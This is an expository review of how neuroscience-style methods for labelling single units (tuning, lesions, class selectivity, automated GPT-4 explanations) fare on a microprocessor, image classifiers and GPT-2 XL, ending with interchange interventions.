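These failures might only show that single transistors are the wrong thing to study, so Jonas and Kording also tried methods that look at many of them at once. They got the best results from the wiring, using an algorithm that sorted transistors into types by their connections. The chip has only one physical kind of transistor, so the types come entirely from how its designers connected them. In the part of the chip that holds three of the registers, one type contained transistors that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. Labels like these are true and describe something about how a transistor works. But an inverter can be used in any number of calculations, and the label doesn't identify which one.

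The transistors' joint activity was harder to interpret. Among 64 transistors, the activity of any two was almost unrelated, yet a model that treated them all as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells and often take it as a clue to how the cells interact, but the transistors that produced it here interact very simply.

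Jonas and Kording also averaged transistor switching within regions of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many cells. The averages looked like brain signals, and different regions had different rhythms. These rhythms are a by-product of the chip's computation, but someone who saw them in a brain might label each region by its rhythm and suggest that the rhythms help regions communicate.

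They then tested which regions influence which by checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. This method, called Granger causality, correctly identified some influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

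The last method used all 3,510 transistors. It reduced their activity to six patterns, a number Jonas and Kording picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. "Clock" is therefore a correct label for a pattern of activity, and a more useful one than "Donkey Kong transistor", but it is little help in understanding how the chip processes information. They could name the patterns only because they already had the list of 25 signals, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

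### Is a chip a fair test?

The obvious objection, developed in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, is that a chip isn't much like a brain or a trained network. Engineers keep the levels of a computer separate so that transistor designers needn't think about games and the same program can run on different hardware. We therefore shouldn't expect transistors to correspond to anything on the screen. Learning has no such separation, because training adjusts every weight a little at a time to improve the final output. This seems to tie the units inside the system to the things it deals with. Researchers do find many units in brains and language models that respond to recognisable things, and they can change behaviour predictably by changing those units.

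This is a good reason to expect labels to be more accurate on trained networks than on a chip. However, the same essay says that neuroscientists can find variables that track the world in both brains and language models, but can't explain how a given outcome comes about as precisely as we can for an engine or a chip. The chip experiment is mainly evidence about explanation, so the objection weakens its pessimistic conclusions about labels more than those about explanation.

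Chips are also brittle, while brains and trained networks have redundant parts, but this redundancy makes single lesions less informative in networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work on language models in which backup components took over when researchers removed the main ones, and later layers compensated for lost earlier ones. Removing one part can therefore make it look more or less important than it is. The paper also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

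Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ from processors. Nerve cells are analogue and noisy, they work in parallel on a huge scale, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. But most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of component, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and Jonas and Kording could observe and change all of it.

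The choice of tests is a more serious weakness. The simulator was too slow for anybody to play the games, so the tests covered only their start-up and missed much of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording acknowledged this and pointed out that neuroscience has the same problem. An entry in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) makes a similar criticism of research on a human brain cell that fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Researchers had tried only a few hundred pictures, so nobody knew what else it would fire at.

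Testing more games would have eliminated the Donkey Kong transistors, but it might not have revealed an adder. A list of 500 games that fail when a transistor breaks describes the transistor better than a list of one, but someone still has to guess that the games all depend on addition. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and more data would not have supplied one. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

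Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed artificial networks as a better test of neuroscience's methods. Researchers can observe and alter every unit, as they can in the chip, but the units are more like nerve cells and the network has learned its task. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how such a network works. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when they relied partly on what they already knew, as may have happened with the list of 25 signals.

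Lindsay suggests grading a method by what follows from its results. The first and lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret. The second is for results that give some intuition but don't suggest an experiment, the third is for results that do suggest one, and the fourth is for results whose experiment comes out as predicted. For example, suppose a method splits the activity in one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier into patterns for the digit and patterns for image noise. If the split is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. The tuning curves on the chip would reach the third grade, since "responds to medium brightness" suggests experiments, but would presumably not reach the fourth.

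Researchers have since applied neuroscience methods to artificial networks. Some remove units, much as neuroscientists study lesions in brains, and *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) describes early work of this kind by Meyes and colleagues, who found that a few units matter far more than the rest. Others measure how selectively units respond to different inputs. Lindsay reports that several of these studies found the tuning of single units to matter much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed. Some scientists, including Kording in later work with Timothy Lillicrap, doubt that many current methods can provide the understanding neuroscientists want.

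### From selective cells to populations

Neuroscientists concentrated on single cells partly because for a long time they could record only one or a few at once, and partly because those recordings gave striking results. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, discovered cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle. This suggested that later stages might combine such cells into detectors for shapes, then objects, and eventually particular people.

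Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name of this idea, the "grandmother cell", to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In the joke, a surgeon removes every brain cell that encodes a patient's mother, then moves on to grandmothers. The grandmother cell became a serious topic, and Barlow's 1972 paper on single units defended a related view. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such a cell existed but admitted they had no good alternative.

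The Jennifer Aniston cell, reported in 2005, seemed to many journalists to be a "grandmother cell", a cell that represents one particular person or thing. But similar cells that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Another cell fired for Bill Clinton and for no other American president. When people looked at a picture that blended Clinton with George Bush, such cells responded according to which man the viewers thought they saw, regardless of how similar the picture was to either. Barwich takes these results as evidence for sparse coding, in which a small group of cells fires together and links things that a person has learned to associate. On this view, the label "Jennifer Aniston" fairly summarized the pictures that happened to produce a response but was a poor guide to what the cell was doing.

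*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) gives two reasons for the move from studying single cells to studying populations. Electrodes can now record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, and many cells in the higher regions of the brain respond to mixtures of things, which may change from one moment to the next. In one memory experiment, an animal had to remember the frequency of a vibration during a delay. The population encoded the frequency throughout, although the pattern of activity that encoded it kept changing. Similarly, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that cells in motor cortex track both the path of a movement and the force of the muscles, so neither label alone is adequate.

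Ebitz and Hayden wrote in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience* (2021) that the population view was "drawing level" with the older single-cell view. But Bayones and colleagues call single-cell analysis indispensable, and say that in many sensory systems a cell's tuning is still among the most direct and interpretable descriptions available.

### Five distinctions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study artificial networks have been repeating this history. The paper describes five distinctions that neuroscientists learned to make, and illustrates them with experiments on brains and on networks. A study needn't address all five, or address them in a fixed order.

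A researcher should distinguish the unit a method measures from the unit that explains the behaviour. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read the details of an animal's task from the population of neurons after leaving out every cell that was individually selective for them. Someone who had studied only the selective cells would have missed this. Hu and colleagues conclude only that choosing single neurons as the unit is a hypothesis to test, not that it is always wrong.

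Information that is present may also go unused. Scientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Huang and colleagues made the same distinction between encoding a concept and using it.

Removing a part can disrupt a behaviour even if the part's job isn't to produce that behaviour. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down. If they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits that depend on the region, so the breakdown didn't reveal the region's own function. Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because the game fails without it is the same mistake. To avoid it, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation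 a part performs, then predicting what an intervention should and shouldn't change.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to show how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, cells in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain become active. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no list of the movements each cell responds to would have revealed.

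Some parts of an explanation apply to many systems, while others apply only to one implementation. In language models, the algorithm for a task can stay fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, even when the components that carry it out change. Similarly, an adder has the same input-output table whichever gates an engineer uses to build it.

How important a component seems can depend on how researchers measure it. In language models, for instance, it can change with the way they corrupt the input and the score they use. Jonas and Kording tested each transistor by forcing it on. If they had forced it off, they might have found a different set of transistors that seemed necessary only for Donkey Kong.

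## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

Labelling individual parts should be more useful for understanding an image classifier than a microprocessor, because the classifier learns from pictures of real things. Researchers have found neurons that respond to cats, aeroplanes or snow, and have argued for years about whether such neurons matter more to a classifier than neurons nobody can describe.

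### How a vision neuron gets its label

Most of the classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. The simplest way to label a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network, pick the few that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This method is still common, though an AI model may now compare the images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranked 50,000 images by how strongly they activated a neuron and showed the top 20 to a model, which judged whether the neuron responded to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones.

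Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a more exact method. They studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and bedrooms. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the images, and marked the positions above that level. A second network, trained to outline things in photographs, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The team then scored every neuron against every concept:

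overlap = positions with both marks / positions with at least one mark

A neuron's label is the concept with the highest score. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, the labels covered 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron learned to detect aeroplanes, although the training data had no labels showing which photographs contained aeroplanes. On a separate collection of images, a cut-off on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

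That neuron's overlap score was only 0.09, and the team counted any score above 0.04 as a match. These scores look worse than they are, because the method always marks about 1% of positions. If trees cover 10% of all positions, a neuron whose marks all fall on trees can't score above 0.1. The outlining network also made many mistakes.

A bigger problem is that the label describes only the neuron's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) notes that neurons which look uninterpretable at their highest activations may be interpretable at lower ones, and vice versa. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's effect on the network, and the inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different from those that activate it most. Scoring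 the labels doesn't always reveal such problems. Oikarinen and colleagues found that many common scores stay the same even after drastic changes to the labels.

People who speak of a "cat neuron" often have another measure in mind, called class selectivity, which uses the classifier's own categories. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activation over the test images in each class, then compared the class with the highest average to all the others:

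selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the top class and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. If a neuron averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is 4/8 = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron with a little information about every class would get a low score. Like a label, the score leaves out the size of the activations and the outgoing weights, so a highly selective neuron can have almost no effect on the output.

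### Deleting selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective neurons matter more than other neurons. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They fixed each neuron at zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

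Deleting the more selective neurons did not generally do more harm than deleting others. DeepMind (2018) summarised this for the public by saying that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. On the digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. On ImageNet, deleting selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others.

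The same paper linked robustness to deletion with generalization, which is accuracy on images the network did not see in training. The researchers shuffled some of the training labels, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network can get such images right only by memorising them. Networks trained this way lost accuracy faster as the researchers deleted more neurons. To test whether this pattern also held with correct labels, they trained 200 networks with the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy under deletion than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

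Their explanation is that a network that memorises has to store more, so it uses more of its capacity and a random deletion is more likely to remove something it needs. This is not direct evidence about labels, because the researchers deleted neurons in random order. The link to selectivity comes from batch normalization, a standard training step that rescales activations, which made networks more robust to deletion and their neurons less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might be harmful, and that studying networks through them might be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for neurons that respond to features such as textures or parts of objects.

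### Training networks to be more or less selective

Deletion shows what happens when a network loses a neuron it has learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. Redundant neurons also make single deletions misleading, as backup components do in language models. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error, and they added a term for selectivity:

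loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, its accuracy was 51.57% and its average selectivity was 0.35. A neuron with that score responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others. With α at −1, average selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and got worse below about 0.10. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 did just as well with its selectivity cut by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy with almost no selectivity.

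Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Inactive neurons don't explain this drop. A neuron could easily raise its selectivity score by staying inactive on most images, but most neurons were still active on at least 80% of inputs when accuracy had already clearly fallen.

The penalty might also have moved selectivity from individual neurons into combinations of them. For instance, the difference between the activations of two neurons that each respond to many classes could still be a perfect cat signal. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Some selectivity probably survived in combinations of neurons in those layers.

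These experiments show that an image classifier can perform well with far fewer "cat neurons" than it would normally learn, but not that it can do without neurons for snow or wheels. Snow appears in several kinds of scene, so a snow detector would have a lower class selectivity than a neuron that fires only for ski resorts, though both are equally easy to label. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional image classifiers.

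### Losses that the average hides

Both studies measured a network's performance over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions and measured accuracy on each class separately. One neuron in AlexNet, an older classifier that they trained on the 365 kinds of scene, responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

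The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A loss of 50 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.14 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same loss would lower it by 0.05 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but no deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

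Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting highly selective neurons harms overall accuracy less than deleting less selective ones, but found that it harms the worst-hit class more. This makes sense if a selective neuron helps a few classes a lot, while a less selective one helps many classes a little. Averaging can't fully explain the earlier study's results, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so losing 50 points in one of them would noticeably lower the average, by five points.

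With 365 classes, the drop in accuracy for the worst-hit class will often be sizeable by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also deleted random directions (random weighted combinations of neurons). The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when single neurons were deleted, so the single neurons were more specialised.

Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in their scene classifier. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The four neurons whose individual deletion reduced this accuracy most were labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". Deleting all four took accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and deleting the 20 most important neurons took it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept only those 20 and deleted the other 492, the network still recognised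 ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy, though it could do little else. They chose the neurons using training images and tested them on new ones, so the test results didn't influence the choice.

This is good evidence that the labelled neurons have roles that fit their labels. But the team found the important neurons by deleting them, and used the labels afterwards to explain the result. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing whether labels predict a neuron's role. They trained a simple model to predict which class would lose the most accuracy if a neuron were deleted, given how well the neuron matched each of a large set of concepts. On new networks the model was right for 38.67% of neurons, far above chance (under 1%). It was still wrong about most neurons, even though it had a much fuller description of each one than a single label gives.

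A stronger test of labels is to choose neurons by label and then change them. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches rather than classifying images. When they deleted the 20 neurons that best matched "tree", 53.3% of the tree pixels disappeared. The buildings stayed intact, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had stood. Activating the 20 "door" neurons added doors to buildings, in a size and style that fitted the location. Activating the same neurons in the sky or over a tree almost never produced a door. The label "door" correctly predicted what the neurons could do, but where doors could appear depended on how the rest of the network used those neurons.

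Labels have also helped people fool classifiers. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons with logical formulas, such as one concept but not another, and uses these to choose a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into an image. Groups of selective neurons can also matter a great deal. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces made a model worse at recognizing faces, and forcing face-selective units on made it more likely to detect a face whatever the picture showed.

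Other deletion studies have had mixed results. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that deleting highly selective neurons reduces performance only slightly, and only in some cases. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none, and that several neurons sometimes represent the same feature. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues disturb many combinations of neurons, rather than deleting one at a time, and use a method from game theory to calculate each neuron's contribution.

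How much a single neuron matters also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet using dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, in the last convolutional layer. This version was two percentage points less accurate, but deleting a single neuron lowered its accuracy on any class much less, and fewer of its neurons matched a concept. Batch normalization also reduced the class-specific information in single neurons, with little change in accuracy. So two networks can perform the same task about equally well but differ in how much neuron labels capture.

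### Neurons compared with other directions

If a network spreads its information over many neurons, single neurons may be the wrong things to label. A layer's response to an image is a list of activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Any other direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, which people can also try to label.

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most from image to image. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers wanted explanations that people could understand and that were complete, meaning that they accurately reflected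 what the network does.

Their first measure of completeness was the share of a layer's variation that a set of directions covers. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components covered 80% of the variation. Covering as much took 2,782 individual neurons, about two-thirds of the layer, even when the researchers started with those that varied most. For the second measure, they removed directions one after another and tracked the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top principal components lowered accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

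The components were certain to do better on the first measure, because they are defined as the directions of greatest variation. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it suggests that neurons in this layer vary together in large groups. The deletion test is better evidence, because the definition doesn't guarantee that directions with a lot of variation matter to the network's answers.

The user study had 22 participants. For each neuron or component, they saw image patches ordered from low to high values next to a shuffled version, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. This shows that people could see a pattern in those patches more easily. The study didn't test whether they could predict the network's answers, which is a much harder task.

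Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should avoid neurons as their basic units. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the numbers may differ for newer designs. Like neuron labels, labels on the 42 components would leave out how the next layer uses the components.

### Neurons that respond to what is missing

Top images can also mislead because a neuron may fire partly in response to the absence of something. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*c* − *l*), where *c* measures how much an image looks like a Border Collie and *l* how much it looks like a Leonberger, another breed of dog. Its top images will all show collies, so its label will be "Border Collie". Nobody would learn from these images that Leonberger features reduce the neuron's activation, since none of them contain any.

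Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. To look for such neurons in ImageNet classifiers, they searched for the image patches that activate each neuron least. They then pasted these into a corner of the 100 images that activated the neuron most, and did the same with random patches and with the most activating ones. The average activations were:

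| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches had little effect. The drop was smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer. Another test used the logical formulas from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, some of which contain a "not". Pasting in the negated concept had no more effect than a random patch. In those formulas, "not trees" means only that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with trees in the test images, so trees may have no effect on the neuron.

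In several ResNet-50 neurons, the absent concept came from a class similar to the one the neuron helped to recognise, as with the collie and the Leonberger. Ruling out the closest alternatives is a sensible way to tell similar breeds apart. Hesse and colleagues present these cases as examples and have not worked out the full mechanism.

Overlooking absences can cause errors in practice. The researchers trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. An existing correction stops a network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. With this correction, the network could still treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. When the researchers also corrected for absence, this rose to 43%. On images without patches, the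 accuracy averaged over benign and malignant lesions rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on data without the bias.

*Causal interpretation of neural network computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) analyses what hidden neurons contribute to the output, whereas most methods look at the patterns that activate them.

Neurons that share a correct category label can still behave differently. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, studied 35 models using the images with which neuroscientists locate brain regions for faces, scenes, bodies and words. They found units selective for such categories in every trained network, then compared these units with the matching regions in eight people, using 515 other images. The responses of one person's brain region had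 a median correlation of 0.71 with another person's, but only 0.56 with the units'. Removing the selective units, or keeping only those, showed that they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses. This test did not measure how well the networks classify images.

The brain's face region responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units did not. The networks' scene units also lacked a property of one of the brain's scene regions, which responds less when a scene contains people.

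## GPT-4's labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bau and colleagues chose their labels for image neurons from a fixed list of concepts. In May 2023, OpenAI published a label in ordinary English for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model it had released in 2019. Huang and colleagues, who audited the labels later that year, called this the largest effort of its kind.

GPT-2 XL reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It is a transformer, a network that alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each token separately. The neurons are in the 48 feed-forward layers, with 6,400 in each. The model has about 1.5 billion parameters.

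People had interpreted neurons in language models by hand, but this takes too long for models with billions of parameters. OpenAI wanted to automate the work because it is hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether it relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users.

### Explain, simulate, score

GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron and helped test it. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), describes the steps. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 then wrote each label from the 20 texts that activated the neuron most, along with their activations, because it wrote better labels from these than from random texts.

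Next, GPT-4 acted as a simulator. It received the label and a piece of text, but not the neuron's real activations, and had to predict the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

score = Σ(*a* − mean *a*)(*s* − mean *s*) / √(Σ(*a* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*s* − mean *s*)²)

A score of 1 means that the actual and simulated activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "He left in 1999" are 0, 0, 2 and 6. Given the label "years", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10. The means are 2 and 2.5, so the score is 40 / √(24 × 75), or about 0.94. The simulator predicted no response to "in" and too large a response to "1999", but correlation ignores the overall scale. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that the simulator got the size of the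 activations right, and a reader needed their size to tell OR from XOR in the two-neuron networks.

OpenAI also had a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change. It then compares this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

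ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activation)

The score is 1 if substituting the simulated activations leaves GPT-2 XL's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it disturbs them as much as substituting the neuron's average activation does. This test gives more weight to errors that affect the output, but it takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. OpenAI also checked that people preferred higher-scoring labels, in case GPT-4 was writing labels that only GPT-4 could use.

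### Mostly low scores

Most of the labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many other neurons that were.

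OpenAI found several ways to raise the scores. It asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. More capable models wrote better labels, though people's labels were still better than GPT-4's. Training the labelled model with a different nonlinear function in its neurons also helped.

Scores improved most when OpenAI labelled directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. OpenAI started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations fitted the label better, and repeated this. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, better than about 98.5% of the original neurons. This fits with superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping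 directions. But OpenAI had adjusted the directions to raise the same score it reported, so the result shows that layer 10 contains directions GPT-4 can describe, but does not show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

OpenAI called its labels imperfect and listed the method's limits. Some neurons are polysemantic, and others may respond to one thing that people have no word for. The labels also leave out a neuron's effects on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, or might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" is equally correct in both cases.

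The labels also omit the mechanism that makes a neuron fire. They describe only a correlation, so even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The procedure also took a lot of computing power. OpenAI hoped to eventually explain whole circuits of neurons and attention heads, and to use the explanations to detect problems like dishonesty, but said it had a long way to go.

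### An audit of the best labels

To find out how accurate the best labels were, Huang and colleagues randomly picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. These neurons were the top 0.6% of the network by score.

For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence around each one. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered those tokens. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95% were valid. They then calculated three numbers for each label:

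precision = inputs that fit the label and make the neuron fire / all inputs that fit the label

recall = inputs that fit the label and make the neuron fire / all inputs that make the neuron fire

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. So on average, a neuron didn't fire on about a third of the inputs its label described, and the label missed about half of the inputs on which the neuron fired. When the team paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, F1 was zero, so the labels carried some information. The recall may slightly understate how well the labels fit, because any activation above zero counted as firing, while GPT-4 had written the labels mainly from strong activations.

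OpenAI's score did not help to identify the better labels among the 300, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range, so the score might still separate a label at 0.2 from one at 0.9. But a user who wants the most trustworthy labels would be choosing among those with high scores like these.

Some of the errors were systematic. One neuron was labelled "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended to miss days that did not follow "on". The day was apparently only part of what it responded to. Another was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and the neuron responded about equally to both. A label about the size of changes would have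 fitted better.

The team examined 100 labels that did not cover all of their neuron's activity, and found at least six that had left out opposites in this way. More often, the neuron also fired on a clear theme unrelated to its label, as polysemantic neurons do. Labels about the form of words, such as spelling, were more precise than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

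Because of the texts OpenAI used for scoring, a label can score over 0.8 and still be wrong about a third of the inputs it describes. OpenAI scored each label on ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5, because the neuron doesn't fire on "2001", which is half of what the label describes.

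The five texts with the strongest activations all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts that the neuron fires there. It makes a visible mistake only if a text contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance that at least one of the five random texts is among them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. The faulty label therefore has roughly a 99.5% chance of a perfect score. To have an even chance of catching the mistake, the scorer would need about 693 random texts instead of five. A test built from the label itself catches it at once, because half of the examples would contain "2001".

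OpenAI's score is defensible if a label is meant to summarise a neuron's typical activity, because an error affecting one text in a thousand hardly matters for ordinary text. Such an error matters much more to someone using labels to find rare behaviour, such as the dishonesty OpenAI hoped to detect.

### Swapping a neuron's value

Even if a neuron's label is correct, the model may not use the neuron for anything related to that label. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which give a neuron the value it has on another input. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation of a neuron labelled "years". They then run the 2023 prompt again with that neuron set to the recorded value and the rest of the model working as usual. If the model relies on this neuron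 for the year, its answer should change to 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not rely on the neuron for the year in this task.

In general, for a base input *b*, a source input *s* and a neuron *a*, the label predicts that

output on *b*, with *a* set to its value on *s* = output on *s*.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of input pairs for which swapping the neuron's activation produces the predicted answer. If 64 of 256 pairs do, the accuracy is 25%. Researchers can also test a group of neurons by swapping their activations together.

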